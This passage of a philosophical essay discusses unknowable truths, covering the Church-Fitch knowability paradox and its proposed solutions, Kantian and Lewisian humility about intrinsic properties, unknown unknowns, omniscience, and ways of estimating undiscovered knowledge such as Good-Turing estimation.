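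Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024) question the second assumption in *Unknowable Truths*. Their argument uses the proposition α, which is true only if everything is exactly as it actually is. Since α implies every truth, joining any truth to α with "and" gives a proposition that is true in the same circumstances as α. The view of propositions that caused a problem for Grim's proof treats the two as the same proposition. They argue that logicians can know α by an easy proof, because one way to state it is "everything that is actually true is true". If so, people already know every truth, but only in the rather thin sense that they know a proposition formed by joining it to α.

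Goodsell and colleagues therefore offer a replacement. Let *d* be "nobody ever knows anything, and the mass of the Sun is exactly *x* kilograms", for some number *x*. The statement "α or *d*" is true, because α is. By the knowability principle, there is a possible situation in which someone knows it. Somebody knows something in that situation, so *d* is false and α must be true. But α is true only if everything is as it actually is, so the situation is the actual one, and someone actually knows "α or *d*". The same reasoning applies to every value of *x*, so people would have to know a separate statement for each possible mass of the Sun. Goodsell and colleagues find this incredible, since nobody will ever think of most of these statements. Church's doubt about fools is therefore not enough to save the knowability principle.

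### Ways to save the principle

The principle appeals to philosophers, usually called anti-realists, who think that nothing can be true unless there could be evidence for it. Michael Dummett, its best-known modern defender, argued that people learn what a statement means by learning what would show it to be true, so a truth that nobody could verify would make little sense.

Williamson pointed out in 1982 that people who hold that every truth is knowable could avoid the worst conclusion of Fitch's proof, that every truth is known, by adopting intuitionistic logic. This logic grew out of the view that a mathematical statement is true only if it has a proof. Refuting the denial of a statement doesn't prove the statement, so intuitionists don't accept the step from "not not A" to "A". They still have to accept that there are no unknown truths, and that if *p* is true then ¬¬K*p*, where K*p* means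 that *p* is known. But they cannot derive K*p*, and they can consistently add that not all truths are known.

The same logic creates a problem by also yielding ¬K*p* → ¬*p*, which means that whatever nobody ever knows is not true. Suppose nobody ever finds out whether the number of oats in Julian's bowl was even. Then nobody knows that it was even, so it was not even. But nobody knows that it was not even, so it is not the case that it was not even, which is a contradiction. The intuitionist therefore cannot admit that nobody ever finds out. She can say only that not every such question gets an answer, without accepting that any particular one goes unanswered.

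Dummett accepted these consequences in 2009. On his reading, "if *p* then ¬¬K*p*" means roughly that if *p* is true, something in principle prevents us from denying that anyone will ever know it. Goodsell and colleagues reply that there are plainly many rocks, deep underground and on distant planets, that nobody ever thinks of. But as with Hofweber's object that nobody ever thinks about, nobody could ever be in a position to assert this of a particular rock. On Dummett's reading of "not", it seems to follow that there are no such rocks.

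Neil Tennant keeps the proof's logic but restricts the principle to what he calls Cartesian statements, those that someone could know without contradiction. This excludes "*p*, and nobody ever knows *p*". Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig object that the only reason for this restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant answers that it preserves the more interesting dispute over whether anything other than logic can make a truth unknowable.

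Williamson tried to show that the restricted principle still leads to a contradiction. Let *p* be "there is a piece of Roman pottery at that spot", and suppose that *p* is true but nobody ever looks. Let *n* be the number of books now on his desk. Then "*p*, and if anyone ever knows *p*, *n* is even" is true, since nobody ever knows *p* and logicians count an "if" with a false condition as true. If someone could know this statement, she would know *p*, and *n* would be even. But what people know can't change whether a given number is even, so *n* must really be even. Replacing "even" with "odd" gives an equally good argument that *n* is odd. Tennant replies that one of the two statements isn't Cartesian. If there are 13 books, for instance, knowing the first statement would require 13 to be even. This blocks the contradiction, but it has the strange result that someone might have to count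 the books on a desk to find out whether the principle applies to a statement about pottery.

Brogaard and Salerno derive the contradiction from statements that Tennant does allow. They assume that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it, and that whatever someone could know is true. If *p* is true, then someone could know *p*, and so could know that someone knows *p*. By the second assumption, someone does know *p*. But that assumption needs a special sense of "could", because in the ordinary sense people could have known that grass was purple if it had been, even though it is green.

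Dummett's restriction, from 2001, is stricter than Tennant's. He applied the principle only to "basic" statements and explained the truth of compound statements through the truth of their parts. "*p*, and nobody ever knows *p*" is compound, so the principle does not apply to it. Tennant complains that the restriction also excludes many compound statements that people can obviously know.

### Knowledge from another possible situation

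In 1985 Dorothy Edgington proposed a different way out. In one of her examples, a comet is breaking up and scientists have one chance to land a probe on it. The probe fails, so nobody ever learns what the comet was made of. But it might have succeeded. In that case the scientists would have known the comet's composition. They would also have known that if the probe had failed, the comet would have been made of the same stuff and nobody would ever have found out. So although nobody in our situation can know that the comet's composition is an unknown truth here, someone in another possible situation could know this about ours. Writing A for "in the actual situation", Edgington's principle is

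A*p* → ◇KA*p*.

There is no contradiction, because the ignorance belongs to one situation and the knowledge to another.

Williamson asks how the successful scientists could have had our situation in mind. When they say "actually", they mean their own situation, so they need a description of ours. If the description leaves out the comet's composition, it may also fit many situations in which the comet is made of something else. If it includes the composition, they know only that a comet made of a certain material is made of that material. Edgington (2010), in *Possible knowledge of unknown truth*, replies that such knowledge is not trivial. She suggests that two situations can share a history up to some point, such as the landing, so the scientists can refer to ours as the other outcome. Schlöder answers that this works only where there are two outcomes. A roll of two dice has 36, so "the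 other outcome" doesn't pick out any one of them.

Schlöder's own solution is to consider only possible worlds that differ from ours because someone successfully carried out an inquiry. If Julian had counted his oats, he could have known that he would have eaten 1,217 of them even if he had not counted. This seems a natural account of what people mean when they call the number knowable. But it doesn't help anyone find out the number, because Julian did not count his oats.

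### An embarrassment for whom?

Williamson calls the result an embarrassment for philosophers who held that all truths are knowable and overlooked a simple counterexample. He does not consider it a paradox, because that principle was never part of common sense.

Kvanvig and others still find the result strange. Claiming that every truth *could* be known seems much more modest than claiming that somebody actually knows each one, yet the proof shows that the two claims are either both true or both false. But this holds only for claims about *all* truths. A single truth, such as the number of oats, can still be knowable without being known. And if the principle that every truth could be known is false, as the proof suggests, it isn't very surprising that it implies another falsehood.

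A believer in an all-knowing God could accept both claims, since she already thinks every truth is known. *Paradox Lost* (2004) treats Fitch's reasoning as an argument for God's existence, but also uses it in an argument that God cannot exist. If an omniscient mind existed, there would be no truths that nobody knows, so it would not run into the limit.

### How little the proof hides

The number of oats was knowable, since Julian could have counted them. The other half of the statement, that nobody will ever know he ate 1,217 oats, can be known by anyone who learns that he didn't count and that no evidence survives. But nobody can know both halves together. Greg Restall, whose proposal Bjerring describes, suggests that anti-realists should claim only that every truth is equivalent to a set of truths joined by "and", each of which someone could know.

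In the proof, "someone" means any knower, so an artificial intelligence is no better placed than a person. Suppose an AI system worked out the number of oats from a video of the breakfast. It would then know that Julian ate 1,217 oats, which would make it false that nobody ever knows this. The AI would not have missed anything about the breakfast. A stronger system of axioms can often settle an undecidable statement, but even a more intelligent system could not know both that Julian ate 1,217 oats and that nobody ever knows it.

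The proof also has no bearing on whether some minds can know more than others. *Paradox Lost* mentions a separate thesis, that whatever is knowable is knowable to creatures like us, and notes that Fitch's reasoning does not count against it. Humphreys (2011), in *Unknowable Truths*, considers what should count as a capability of "enhanced agents" and whether they could get beyond the concepts they developed with.

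Goodsell and colleagues describe a more substantial kind of unknowable truth. Suppose that no mind in the history of the universe ever rises above a certain level of sophistication. A detailed enough description of the world's basic properties would then imply that no mind above that level exists. If the description is so intricate that only such a mind could know it, then nobody could, because the existence of that mind would make the description false. A more capable machine would raise the level, but as long as there is a highest level, there could be another description beyond it. A mind above the highest level might have known most of the description, but not the part implying that no such mind exists.

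### Joining two people's ignorance

Rescher gives a shorter argument for the weaker conclusion that there are facts nobody knows. Suppose Ann has a coin in her pocket and Ben has a key in his, and neither knows what the other has. Then neither knows the combined fact that Ann has a coin and Ben has a key. If everyone is ignorant of at least one fact, combining one such fact for each person gives a fact that nobody knows.

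In his review of *Ignorance* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, René van Woudenberg questions whether two facts always combine into a third. If his car is blue and your father is in his eighties, it is far from obvious that these two facts are parts of a further fact. The objection has some force if facts are pieces of the world, but much less if they are true statements, because joining two true statements with "and" makes another true statement.

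Van Woudenberg also takes the argument to be about facts that nobody *could* know, but it can't establish that such facts exist. Ann and Ben could learn the unknown fact just by emptying their pockets. Rescher concludes only that there are facts nobody knows, but that is what the Church-Fitch proof needs. If nobody ever knows the long fact, then "the long fact holds, and nobody ever knows it" is a truth that nobody could know. Even without Rescher's argument, most people will grant that there are unknown facts, though they can't name one.

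The review raises a similar doubt about Rescher's claim that nobody could identify the people whose lives a safety measure saved. To know that a traffic light saved Sam, one would have to know that without the light he would have taken the same route and a truck would have hit him. That may be very hard to establish, but van Woudenberg sees no reason why an all-knowing agent could not know it. He therefore distinguishes what beings with human abilities cannot know from what is unknowable in itself. The Church-Fitch truths are unknowable in themselves, but only because of how they mention knowledge.

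### Kant on things as they appear

Immanuel Kant's argument concerns the nature of things, so if it works, much more is unknowable than a few specially constructed statements. Brogaard and Salerno list his philosophy among those that arguably imply the knowability principle, although he is famous for saying that things in themselves are unknowable. Kant tied truth to possible experience only for objects in space and time, not for things in themselves. For example, he wrote that there might be inhabitants of the Moon whom nobody had ever seen, and that this meant only that people could come across them in the course of possible experience.

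Kant's argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) starts from the fact that human beings do not create the objects they know, so objects have to affect their senses. The senses present everything in space and time, and Kant argued that space and time are forms the human mind contributes. In his view, this explains how people can know that the truths of geometry apply to every object before they have met it. He concluded that people know objects only as they appear under these forms, not as they are apart from them.

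The nineteenth-century philosopher Adolf Trendelenburg pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Space might be both a form that the mind contributes and a feature of things in themselves, just as grass seen through green glasses really is green. Kant could reply that we would have no way of knowing this, but then he should conclude that we don't know whether things in themselves are spatial, and he claims that they are not. His example of geometry is also less convincing now, because he thought people could know the geometry of space without measuring it, but astronomers have to measure whether space is curved.

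Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi raised a different problem in 1787. Kant seems to say that things in themselves affect our senses, but he also restricts knowledge of causes to appearances. Jacobi complained that he could not enter Kant's system without assuming that things in themselves affect us, but could not stay in it with that assumption.

### What a thing does and what it is

In *Kantian Humility* (1998), the philosopher Rae Langton builds an argument on the part of Kant's view that Jacobi found troublesome. She takes "things in themselves" to mean things with their *intrinsic* properties, the properties a thing has regardless of what else exists.

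1. People know things only through being affected by them.
2. How a thing affects others depends on its causal powers, such as the power to attract or repel.
3. Its intrinsic properties do not by themselves settle which powers it has. Under different laws, a thing with the same intrinsic properties could have had different powers.
4. So knowing a thing's powers does not give people knowledge of its intrinsic properties.

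This version doesn't require the mind to contribute space or time. Some Kant scholars think this makes it a poor reading of Kant, for whom that contribution was central, but the argument doesn't depend on being faithful to Kant.

The American philosopher David Lewis reached a similar conclusion from the way science introduces its terms, in a paper called "Ramseyan Humility", published in 2009 after his death. Suppose that physicists had a complete and true theory T, containing terms *t*₁ to *t*ₙ for the fundamental properties. Following an idea of Frank Ramsey's, we can replace each of these terms with a variable:

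∃*x*₁ … ∃*x*ₙ T(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

The result is the claim that some properties are related to each other, and to what people observe, in just the way T describes. It predicts all the same observations as T. "Mass", for example, now names whatever property makes things resist acceleration and attract one another, and "charge" names whatever property plays another role.

Suppose property A plays the mass role and property B the charge role. Lewis thought the laws of nature could have been different, so B could have played the mass role and A the charge role, with everything else unchanged. The planets would have moved in the same way, and every instrument would have given the same readings. So people cannot find out by observation whether A or B plays the mass role, and even a complete physics would not settle the question. This did not trouble Lewis, because he saw no reason to assume that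 he could know everything.

Some philosophers deny that A and B could swap roles. If a property is nothing more than its causal role, then whatever plays the mass role *is* mass, so Lewis has described a single possibility twice and nothing is hidden. But then everything would consist of powers to affect other things, which would themselves consist only of such powers, and it is hard to say what the powers belong to. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a real problem or just a demand for something physics doesn't need.

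In "Quiddistic Knowledge" (2005), Jonathan Schaffer replies to Lewis by accepting that the swap is possible but denying that it makes us ignorant. He compares Lewis's argument with an old sceptical one. No experience can rule out that a person is a brain in a vat, receiving false signals from a computer, but most philosophers think she can still know she has hands. If she can know that without evidence that rules out every alternative, he argues, it is unfair to require such evidence only for knowledge of fundamental properties. Any answer to the general sceptic, such as the view that people may believe the best explanation of their evidence, should also answer Lewis.

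The comparison is good, but there may be reasons to prefer a world of real hands to a vat, for instance because the vat needs a computer and somebody to run it. The two worlds in Lewis's example are equally simple and explain the evidence equally well. Schaffer can say that people know that *mass* plays the mass role, because mass is the property that has affected them all along. Still, that resembles knowing that the person at the door rang the bell, which is knowledge about a particular person but not knowledge of who she is. Schaffer's reply casts doubt on whether Lewis has found a fact nobody can know, but it casts less doubt on the claim that people lack a fuller grasp of what mass is.

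### Minds that learn through causes

Langton's first premise holds for any mind that learns by being affected, so if the rest of her argument is right, its conclusion applies well beyond human beings. A new instrument, such as a neutrino detector, reveals more of what things do by producing more effects. A robot with a thousand kinds of sensor would be in the same position, as would a language model, which learns largely from text by people whom the world has affected. Greater intelligence would not help either, because the evidence is the same in the two swapped worlds and reasoning from it could not tell them apart.

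Kant thought people cannot settle whether all finite thinking beings perceive objects in space and time or only humans do. But he held that any mind that must be affected by objects to know them would know only appearances, whatever form its perception takes. He contrasted such minds with a divine mind, whose knowledge of objects would bring them into existence.

A possible exception is a mind's knowledge of itself. Bertrand Russell suggested in the 1920s that physics describes only the structure of the world, but that people are directly aware of some of the events that have this structure, namely their own conscious experiences. On this view, a pain is more than whatever makes a person wince, and someone who feels it knows what it is like in itself. Kant would have disagreed, since he thought that people know even their own minds only as they appear to themselves, and Lewis rejected the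 idea because he was a materialist. Even if Russell was right, it is unclear how far this knowledge extends beyond the mind that has it.

The ignorance Lewis describes would not stop anyone from explaining or predicting how things behave. If A and B had swapped roles, physicists would have discovered the same laws by the same experiments, and engineers relying on those laws would have built the same machines.

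## What follows from the possibility of unknown unknowns?

The truths in the Church-Fitch proof are unknowable, but people can at least say what they are. There may also be facts that nobody has thought to ask about. In 1968 the American Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of developing complex weapons into "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", which people in the defence industry called "unk-unks" for short. A well-known case of an unknown unknown is the metal fatigue that destroyed two de Havilland Comet airliners in 1954. Engineers knew that metal weakens under repeated stress, but they did not suspect that ordinary flights would crack the cabin so soon.

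Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked him about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered that besides the things we know we don't know, there are "the ones we don't know we don't know". He was right that a lack of reports doesn't prove that nothing has happened, but it doesn't suggest that something has, either.

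The philosophical argument has two premises.

1. There may be facts of which a knower has no idea, so that it does not even occur to her to ask about them.
2. Nothing she knows would reveal these facts to her.

People draw at least three conclusions from the possibility of unknown unknowns: that no knower can certify that her knowledge is complete, that no knower knows anything securely, and that most of reality is unknown. That possibility alone is enough to raise doubt about completeness, but it is much less clear how it could show that existing knowledge is insecure or that the unknown part is large.

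### Knowing that something is missing

Rescher argues that people can know about their own ignorance only in general terms. For example, Caesar could have known that there were facts about his sword he did not know, but he could not have known that its tungsten content was one of them.

In his review of Rescher's *Ignorance*, van Woudenberg replies that we can state our ignorance specifically by putting it as a question. He can say without contradiction, for example, that he doesn't know whether Jack has a Buick. Caesar could have wondered whether his sword was heavier than Brutus's, but without the concept of tungsten, he could not have wondered whether the sword contained any. A person with a known unknown lacks only the answer, while a person with an unknown unknown lacks the question too. Rescher mentions a crossword solver who needs a five-letter word beginning with G that means "visitor".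 She already knows a good deal about the word she is missing, but Caesar had no such information about tungsten.

Lacking a concept is only one reason someone may never ask a question. A person who has never wondered whether there is a spider behind her wardrobe still has the concepts she needs to ask. So an unknown unknown need not be inconceivable, and many are probably ordinary.

People also tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions. Rescher's example is the far side of the Moon, where nobody expected to find much besides craters. A Soviet probe took the first photographs in 1959. The far side does have craters, but it has very few of the dark plains that cover about a third of the near side.

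Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, shows that under plausible assumptions nobody can know that she has second-order ignorance. A person is ignorant about *p* if she doesn't know whether *p* is true, and has second-order ignorance if she doesn't know whether she is ignorant about *p*. A short proof assumes that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that people know the consequences of what they know.

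1. If Ann knows whether *p* is true, then she knows that she is not ignorant about *p*.
2. So if Ann doesn't know whether she is ignorant about *p*, she must be ignorant about *p*.
3. Suppose Ann knows that she has this second-order ignorance. By step 2, she can work out that she is ignorant about *p*.
4. But then she does know whether she is ignorant about *p*, which contradicts step 3.

The assumption that people always know what they know is doubtful. A student may be unsure whether she knows the date of a battle until she tries to write it down, and she seems able to notice that she is unsure. One could allow for such cases by using two standards of knowledge, one stricter than the other. *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* does something similar, though for technical reasons.

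Even if the assumptions hold, the proof applies only to a person's knowledge of her own ignorance about a particular *p*. Ann can still know that she has second-order ignorance about *some* questions, and a modern chemist can know exactly what Caesar did not know.

### Where knowledge can be complete

We can sometimes verify that our knowledge of something is complete. Noughts and crosses, for example, has 5,478 possible positions. A computer can list them all, work backwards from the finished games, and find the best move in each. The game is a draw if both sides play well. No other position can turn up, because the rules determine which positions are possible.

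People can solve a game without knowing everything about it. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts is a draw with perfect play. They did not need to work out the result of each of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

Some infinite subjects are closed in the same way. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger studied the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. It can express, for instance, that every number is either even or odd:

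∀*x*∃*y*(*x* = *y* + *y* or *x* = *y* + *y* + 1).

Presburger found a mechanical procedure that decides whether any statement of this kind is true. Nobody can store all the answers, since there are infinitely many statements, but someone who has the procedure can be sure that it can answer every question in the language. In practice, it can be too slow to use on long statements.

Rescher accepts that some fields of knowledge are finite, such as the contents of Boston's 1995 telephone directory. But he thinks no natural science, such as physics or medicine, is finite. The difference seems to be that a game's rules or a directory's covers mark out everything that belongs to it, but nobody has a list of everything that belongs to physics. Even if physicists identified every particle their instruments could detect, they could not rule out one that interacts too weakly to leave a trace.

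Even in a closed domain, a guarantee of complete knowledge covers only the questions inside that domain. Someone who has memorised a telephone directory may not know which subscribers have died. A program that solves a game may also contain a mistake, although other people can check it. The argument from unknown unknowns therefore supports the narrower conclusion that nobody can certify their knowledge of a subject as complete without a way to establish what all the questions are.

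### Could an all-knowing being know that it is one?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives the usual definition, that a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. Such a being would therefore have to know that it is omniscient. The philosopher Robert Bass argues that no being could know this about itself, and therefore that no omniscient being exists.

Bass imagines an apparently omniscient being called Todd, and "hiders", which can conceal their existence perfectly from everyone else. If a hider is hiding, there is a fact that Todd doesn't know. If there are no hiders but there could have been, Bass thinks Todd still doesn't know that there are none, because everything would seem the same to him if some were hiding. So to be omniscient, Todd has to know that hiders are *impossible*. But the idea of a hider isn't obviously contradictory. The existence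 of an omniscient being would rule hiders out, but Todd can't assume that such a being exists, because that is what he is trying to find out.

A believer might answer that God created everything else, and so would know if he had created any hiders. Bass replies that, on the orthodox view, God himself was not created. A hider might be uncreated too, and God would not know about it.

Bass admits that he hasn't shown that hiders are possible in the widest sense, so it may be hiders, not omniscient beings, that are impossible. He therefore adds what he calls the identification problem. Even if Todd had a proof that an omniscient being exists, he would still have to know that *he* was that being. Bass compares him to an all-powerful being who has never failed at anything. For all she can tell, she may never have tried anything beyond her powers, or someone may have been secretly helping her.

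The argument is strong against a being that learns by investigation. Like the being who has never failed, a computer that had correctly answered every question it was ever asked could not infer from its record that there were no further questions.

The argument is weaker against God as many theologians describe him. Thomas Aquinas held that God does not gain knowledge by deducing conclusions from premises, and the American philosopher William Alston suggested that God is immediately aware of every truth. A being like that would not need to work out which being it was. Bass answers that if hiders are impossible, there must be a proof of this, so Todd doesn't need direct awareness. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that direct awareness is impossible.

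Bass also seems to hold Todd to a higher standard than other people. He allows that a woman called Susan can know it is raining, even though she can't rule out that a film studio's special-effects team is deceiving her. He says hiders are different because, by definition, nobody could detect them. This is true, but it counts against Todd only if he must learn about hiders by detecting them or proving something about them.

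In a footnote, Bass describes hiders that only some minds can find. Martians might detect hiders that people cannot, Jupiterians might detect hiders that Martians cannot, and so on without end. In that case there would be no greatest possible knower, just as there is no largest whole number.

### Does anyone know anything securely?

Rescher distinguishes ignorance, which is lacking a fact, from error, which is getting it wrong. Caesar didn't know that his sword contained tungsten, but that didn't make him wrong to think it was sharp. Incomplete knowledge is insecure only if some of the missing facts would overturn what the knower believes.

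If "secure" means that no possible discovery could cast doubt on a belief, then hardly any belief about the world is secure. Susan's belief about the rain is not secure in this sense, yet most people would say that she knows it is raining. Rescher points out that the more extreme conclusion that nobody knows anything also undermines itself, because nobody could know that it was true.

The missing premise is more plausible for scientific theories. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about 38 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century. He suggested that an unseen planet or a ring of small bodies was pulling on Mercury. This was sensible, since similar reasoning had led him to Neptune in 1846. Other astronomers considered a flattened Sun or a small change to Newton's law. In 1915 Albert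 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time, which was not among the explanations Le Verrier had proposed.

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of good alternatives to the theories they accepted. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, which is reliable only if the truth is among the theories they have considered. Stanford's main examples come from the study of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same line of inherited material. August Weismann developed such a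 theory in the following decades, but Stanford says that the evidence of Darwin's time already supported such alternatives well. Stanford infers from this record that today's scientists are probably missing good alternatives too, at least where they theorise about things far removed from observation.

Anjan Chakravartty replies that an unconceived theory threatens only the parts of a current theory that it would replace. Einstein's theory gives almost the same planetary orbits as Newton's, and engineers can still plan most space flights with Newton's equations. But it is hard to tell which parts of a theory will survive until its replacement arrives. Nineteenth-century physicists might well have expected Newton's force of gravity to survive, but Einstein's theory has no such force.

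Ludwig Fahrbach objects that the historical record is less representative than it looks, because most scientific work is recent. If the amount of research doubles every 20 years, three quarters of all research was done in the last 40. The theories that have survived this work have passed far more tests than Darwin's theory of heredity did. Stanford answers that more research doesn't necessarily produce a wider range of ideas. He thinks peer review and competition for grants have made scientists more cautious, so they may now be less likely to explore unusual alternatives.

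Both points are somewhat persuasive, but neither establishes how likely a particular theory is to be wrong. The history is a good reason for caution about fundamental theories that scientists accepted by elimination. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that blood circulates, which people can observe in several independent ways.

### Astronomers who look too late

Stanford's scientists had the evidence but did not think of the right theory. In *The return of a static universe and the end of cosmology*, Krauss and Scherrer (2007) describe the opposite problem, in which future astronomers may be able to think of an expanding universe but will have no evidence for it.

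Astronomers today have three main kinds of evidence for the Big Bang. They see distant galaxies receding, detect the cosmic microwave background, and find about as much helium and other light elements as a hot early universe should have produced. If dark energy keeps its strength, all three will eventually be lost. The expansion will carry every distant galaxy out of sight, leaving only the Milky Way and its near neighbours, which will have merged into a single galaxy. It will also stretch the background radiation until the thin gas between the stars blocks it. Stars will have made so much new helium that the original amount will be hard to identify.

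Vanderbilt University's *Award-winning essay predicts dark energy will be the death of cosmology* (2007) places these astronomers about three trillion years in the future and assumes that their instruments are as good as ours. They would probably conclude that the universe is static, as most scientists believed at the start of the twentieth century. Mirsky's *Future Cosmologists Doomed to Err* quotes the prediction that they will use the best science they can and "come up with exactly the wrong answer".

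Krauss and Scherrer call these observers "fundamentally incapable" of determining the true nature of the universe, which may be too strong. Avi Loeb has suggested the observers could track stars that escape from the merged galaxy, since the expansion would speed these stars up as they moved away. A theorist might also notice that a static universe is unstable under Einstein's equations. The prediction itself depends on dark energy staying constant, which the recent DESI results put in some doubt.

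If the prediction is right, the astronomers would still know their chemistry and the orbits of the stars around them. They would be wrong about the universe as a whole because they assumed the part they could see was typical. The case therefore gives little support to the claim that nobody knows anything securely, but it does count against any claim to a complete cosmology. Astronomers today cannot rule out that something equally important disappeared from view before anyone existed to see it.

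### Leaving room for "none of the above"

A careful thinker might prepare for surprises by giving some probability to explanations nobody has thought of. The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended adding a "catch-all" hypothesis, which is true if all the listed hypotheses are false.

In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how likely the hypothesis makes the new evidence, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose an astronomer in 1860 wants to know why Mercury's orbit turns too fast. She searches for years for a hidden planet that could explain it and finds nothing.

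| Explanation | Probability before the search | Chance of finding nothing if it is true | Probability after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unseen planet | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| A ring of small bodies | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| None of the above | 10% | 40% | 40% |

The products in the three rows are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04. They add up to 0.10, and dividing each by 0.10 gives the last column. The failed search has made "none of the above" the most probable explanation. If she had left out "none of the above" and begun with the planet twice as likely as the ring, she would have ended with 50% for each and been certain that one of them was true, although both were false.

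The 40% figure is the weak point. The astronomer can estimate how often she would miss a planet, but she cannot calculate what to expect from a theory that nobody has stated. If she had used 90% instead, the final probability of "none of the above" would have been 60%, and with 10% it would have been about 14%. Stanford's history might help her decide how much probability to reserve at the start, but it is little help in judging how well an unknown theory would fit a particular observation.

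The probability assigned to a new theory also has to come from somewhere. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that when a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses should stay the same. So if someone told the astronomer about curved space after her search, the planet and the ring would remain equally probable. This seems right when the new idea has no special connection with either hypothesis, but is less convincing when it makes one of them look worse, for instance by exposing an assumption on which that hypothesis depends.

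### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

The astronomer knows that she may have missed something, so she can include a row for that possibility in her table. Caesar could not have included a row for tungsten because he had no concept of it. This kind of unawareness is surprisingly hard to model mathematically.

Economists usually represent what people know with a set Ω of possible states of the world. An event *E* is the set of states in which something is true, for example, that Caesar's sword contains tungsten. K(*E*) is the set of states in which Caesar knows *E*, and U(*E*) is the set in which he is unaware of it. ¬*E* is the set of all states not in *E*, ∅ is the empty set, and *A* ⊆ *B* means that every state in *A* is also in *B*. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini made three assumptions about unawareness.

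| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| U(*E*) ⊆ ¬K(*E*) and U(*E*) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(*E*)) | If he is unaware of *E*, he doesn't know *E*, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it |
| K(U(*E*)) = ∅ | He never knows that he is unaware of *E* in particular |
| U(*E*) ⊆ U(U(*E*)) | If he is unaware of *E*, he is also unaware of being unaware of it |

All three seem reasonable, but together they lead to trouble. Suppose Caesar is unaware of *E*. By the last assumption, he is unaware of U(*E*). So, by the assumption in the top row, he doesn't know that he doesn't know U(*E*). But he never knows U(*E*) in any state, which means that "he doesn't know U(*E*)" is true in every state. The event that is true in every state is Ω itself, so Caesar doesn't know Ω:

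U(*E*) ⊆ U(U(*E*)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(*E*))) = ¬K(Ω).

Ω is also the event that it is either raining or not raining. Standard models assume that everyone knows Ω, which means Caesar cannot be unaware of anything. A modeller could drop that assumption but still hold that anyone who knows an event knows everything that follows from it. Caesar would then know nothing, because Ω follows from every event and he doesn't know Ω.

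Caesar obviously knew many things, so this result shows a fault in the model, not that a knower with even one unknown unknown knows nothing securely. The model treats two statements as the same event whenever they are true in the same states, much like the view of propositions that caused a problem for Grim's proof. So it cannot distinguish a truism about the weather, which Caesar could easily think, from a statement about his unawareness of tungsten, which he could not.

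Later models avoid the problem by making this distinction. A model published in 2006 by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper has several sets of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others. The states in Caesar's set might differ in how heavy or sharp his sword is, but their descriptions don't include tungsten. The states in a chemist's set can also differ in whether the sword contains tungsten. Caesar can then know that his sword is sharp while being unaware of what it contains. The modeller needs the richer vocabulary to describe what Caesar is missing, so nobody can use such a model to list their own unknown unknowns.

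### How much is missing?

Isaac Newton compared himself to a boy on the seashore, with the great ocean of truth undiscovered before him. Rescher quotes the comparison with approval, but argues that we can't measure how much remains undiscovered. Early geographers who knew that the Earth was roughly a sphere could estimate its surface area, and so how much of it they had not explored. A crossword solver can count the empty squares. Rescher thinks we can't do the same for knowledge in general, because we don't know how much there is to know. If he is right, the possibility of unknown unknowns gives no reason to say either that most of reality is unknown or that most of it is known.

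The number of unanswered questions in science doesn't measure ignorance, because it can grow without people becoming more ignorant. Answering one question usually raises others, and Van Woudenberg, discussing Rescher's version of this idea, accepts that the number of unanswered questions may grow as inquiry advances. Many of the new questions were unknown unknowns before, and noticing them is progress.

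In some cases people can estimate how much they have missed without knowing the total. The British statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's from their wartime work on codes. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 animals in a forest, and 60 of them belong to species that she has caught only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is

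60/1,000 = 6%.

To see why, suppose she picks one of her 1,000 animals at random and sets it aside. The chance that it is the only one of its species is 60 in 1,000. If it is, someone who had seen only the other 999 would count it as a new species. If she caught the animals at random, the next one she catches is no different from the one she set aside, so the chance that it belongs to a new species should be about the same. If 30 other species turned up exactly twice, the standard error of this estimate is about one percentage point.

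Rescher's claim that we can form "no sensible estimate" of what people could know but don't is too sweeping, because the naturalist made such an estimate without a list of the forest's species. But she estimated the chance that the next animal would belong to a new species, not the number of species still to find. The 6% of animals that belong to unseen species might consist of 60 species that each make up one animal in 1,000, or of 60,000 species that each make up one in a million.

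The method also assumes that each catch is an independent draw from the same population, and that the naturalist can tell the species apart. The estimate doesn't cover bats if her traps never catch them, and it no longer applies if she moves to another forest. Researchers have used the same idea, with similar assumptions, to study language models' mistakes about rarely mentioned facts.

Scientific discoveries do not fit these assumptions well. Scientists look where their instruments work and where they expect to find something, so what they have found is not a random sample of what there is. In the early 1670s, a naturalist counting the animals he could see in a Dutch lake might have gone weeks without finding a new species and estimated that almost none were left to find. In 1674 Antonie van Leeuwenhoek put lake water under a microscope and saw that it was full of tiny living things.

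## What can no machine prove, compute or predict?

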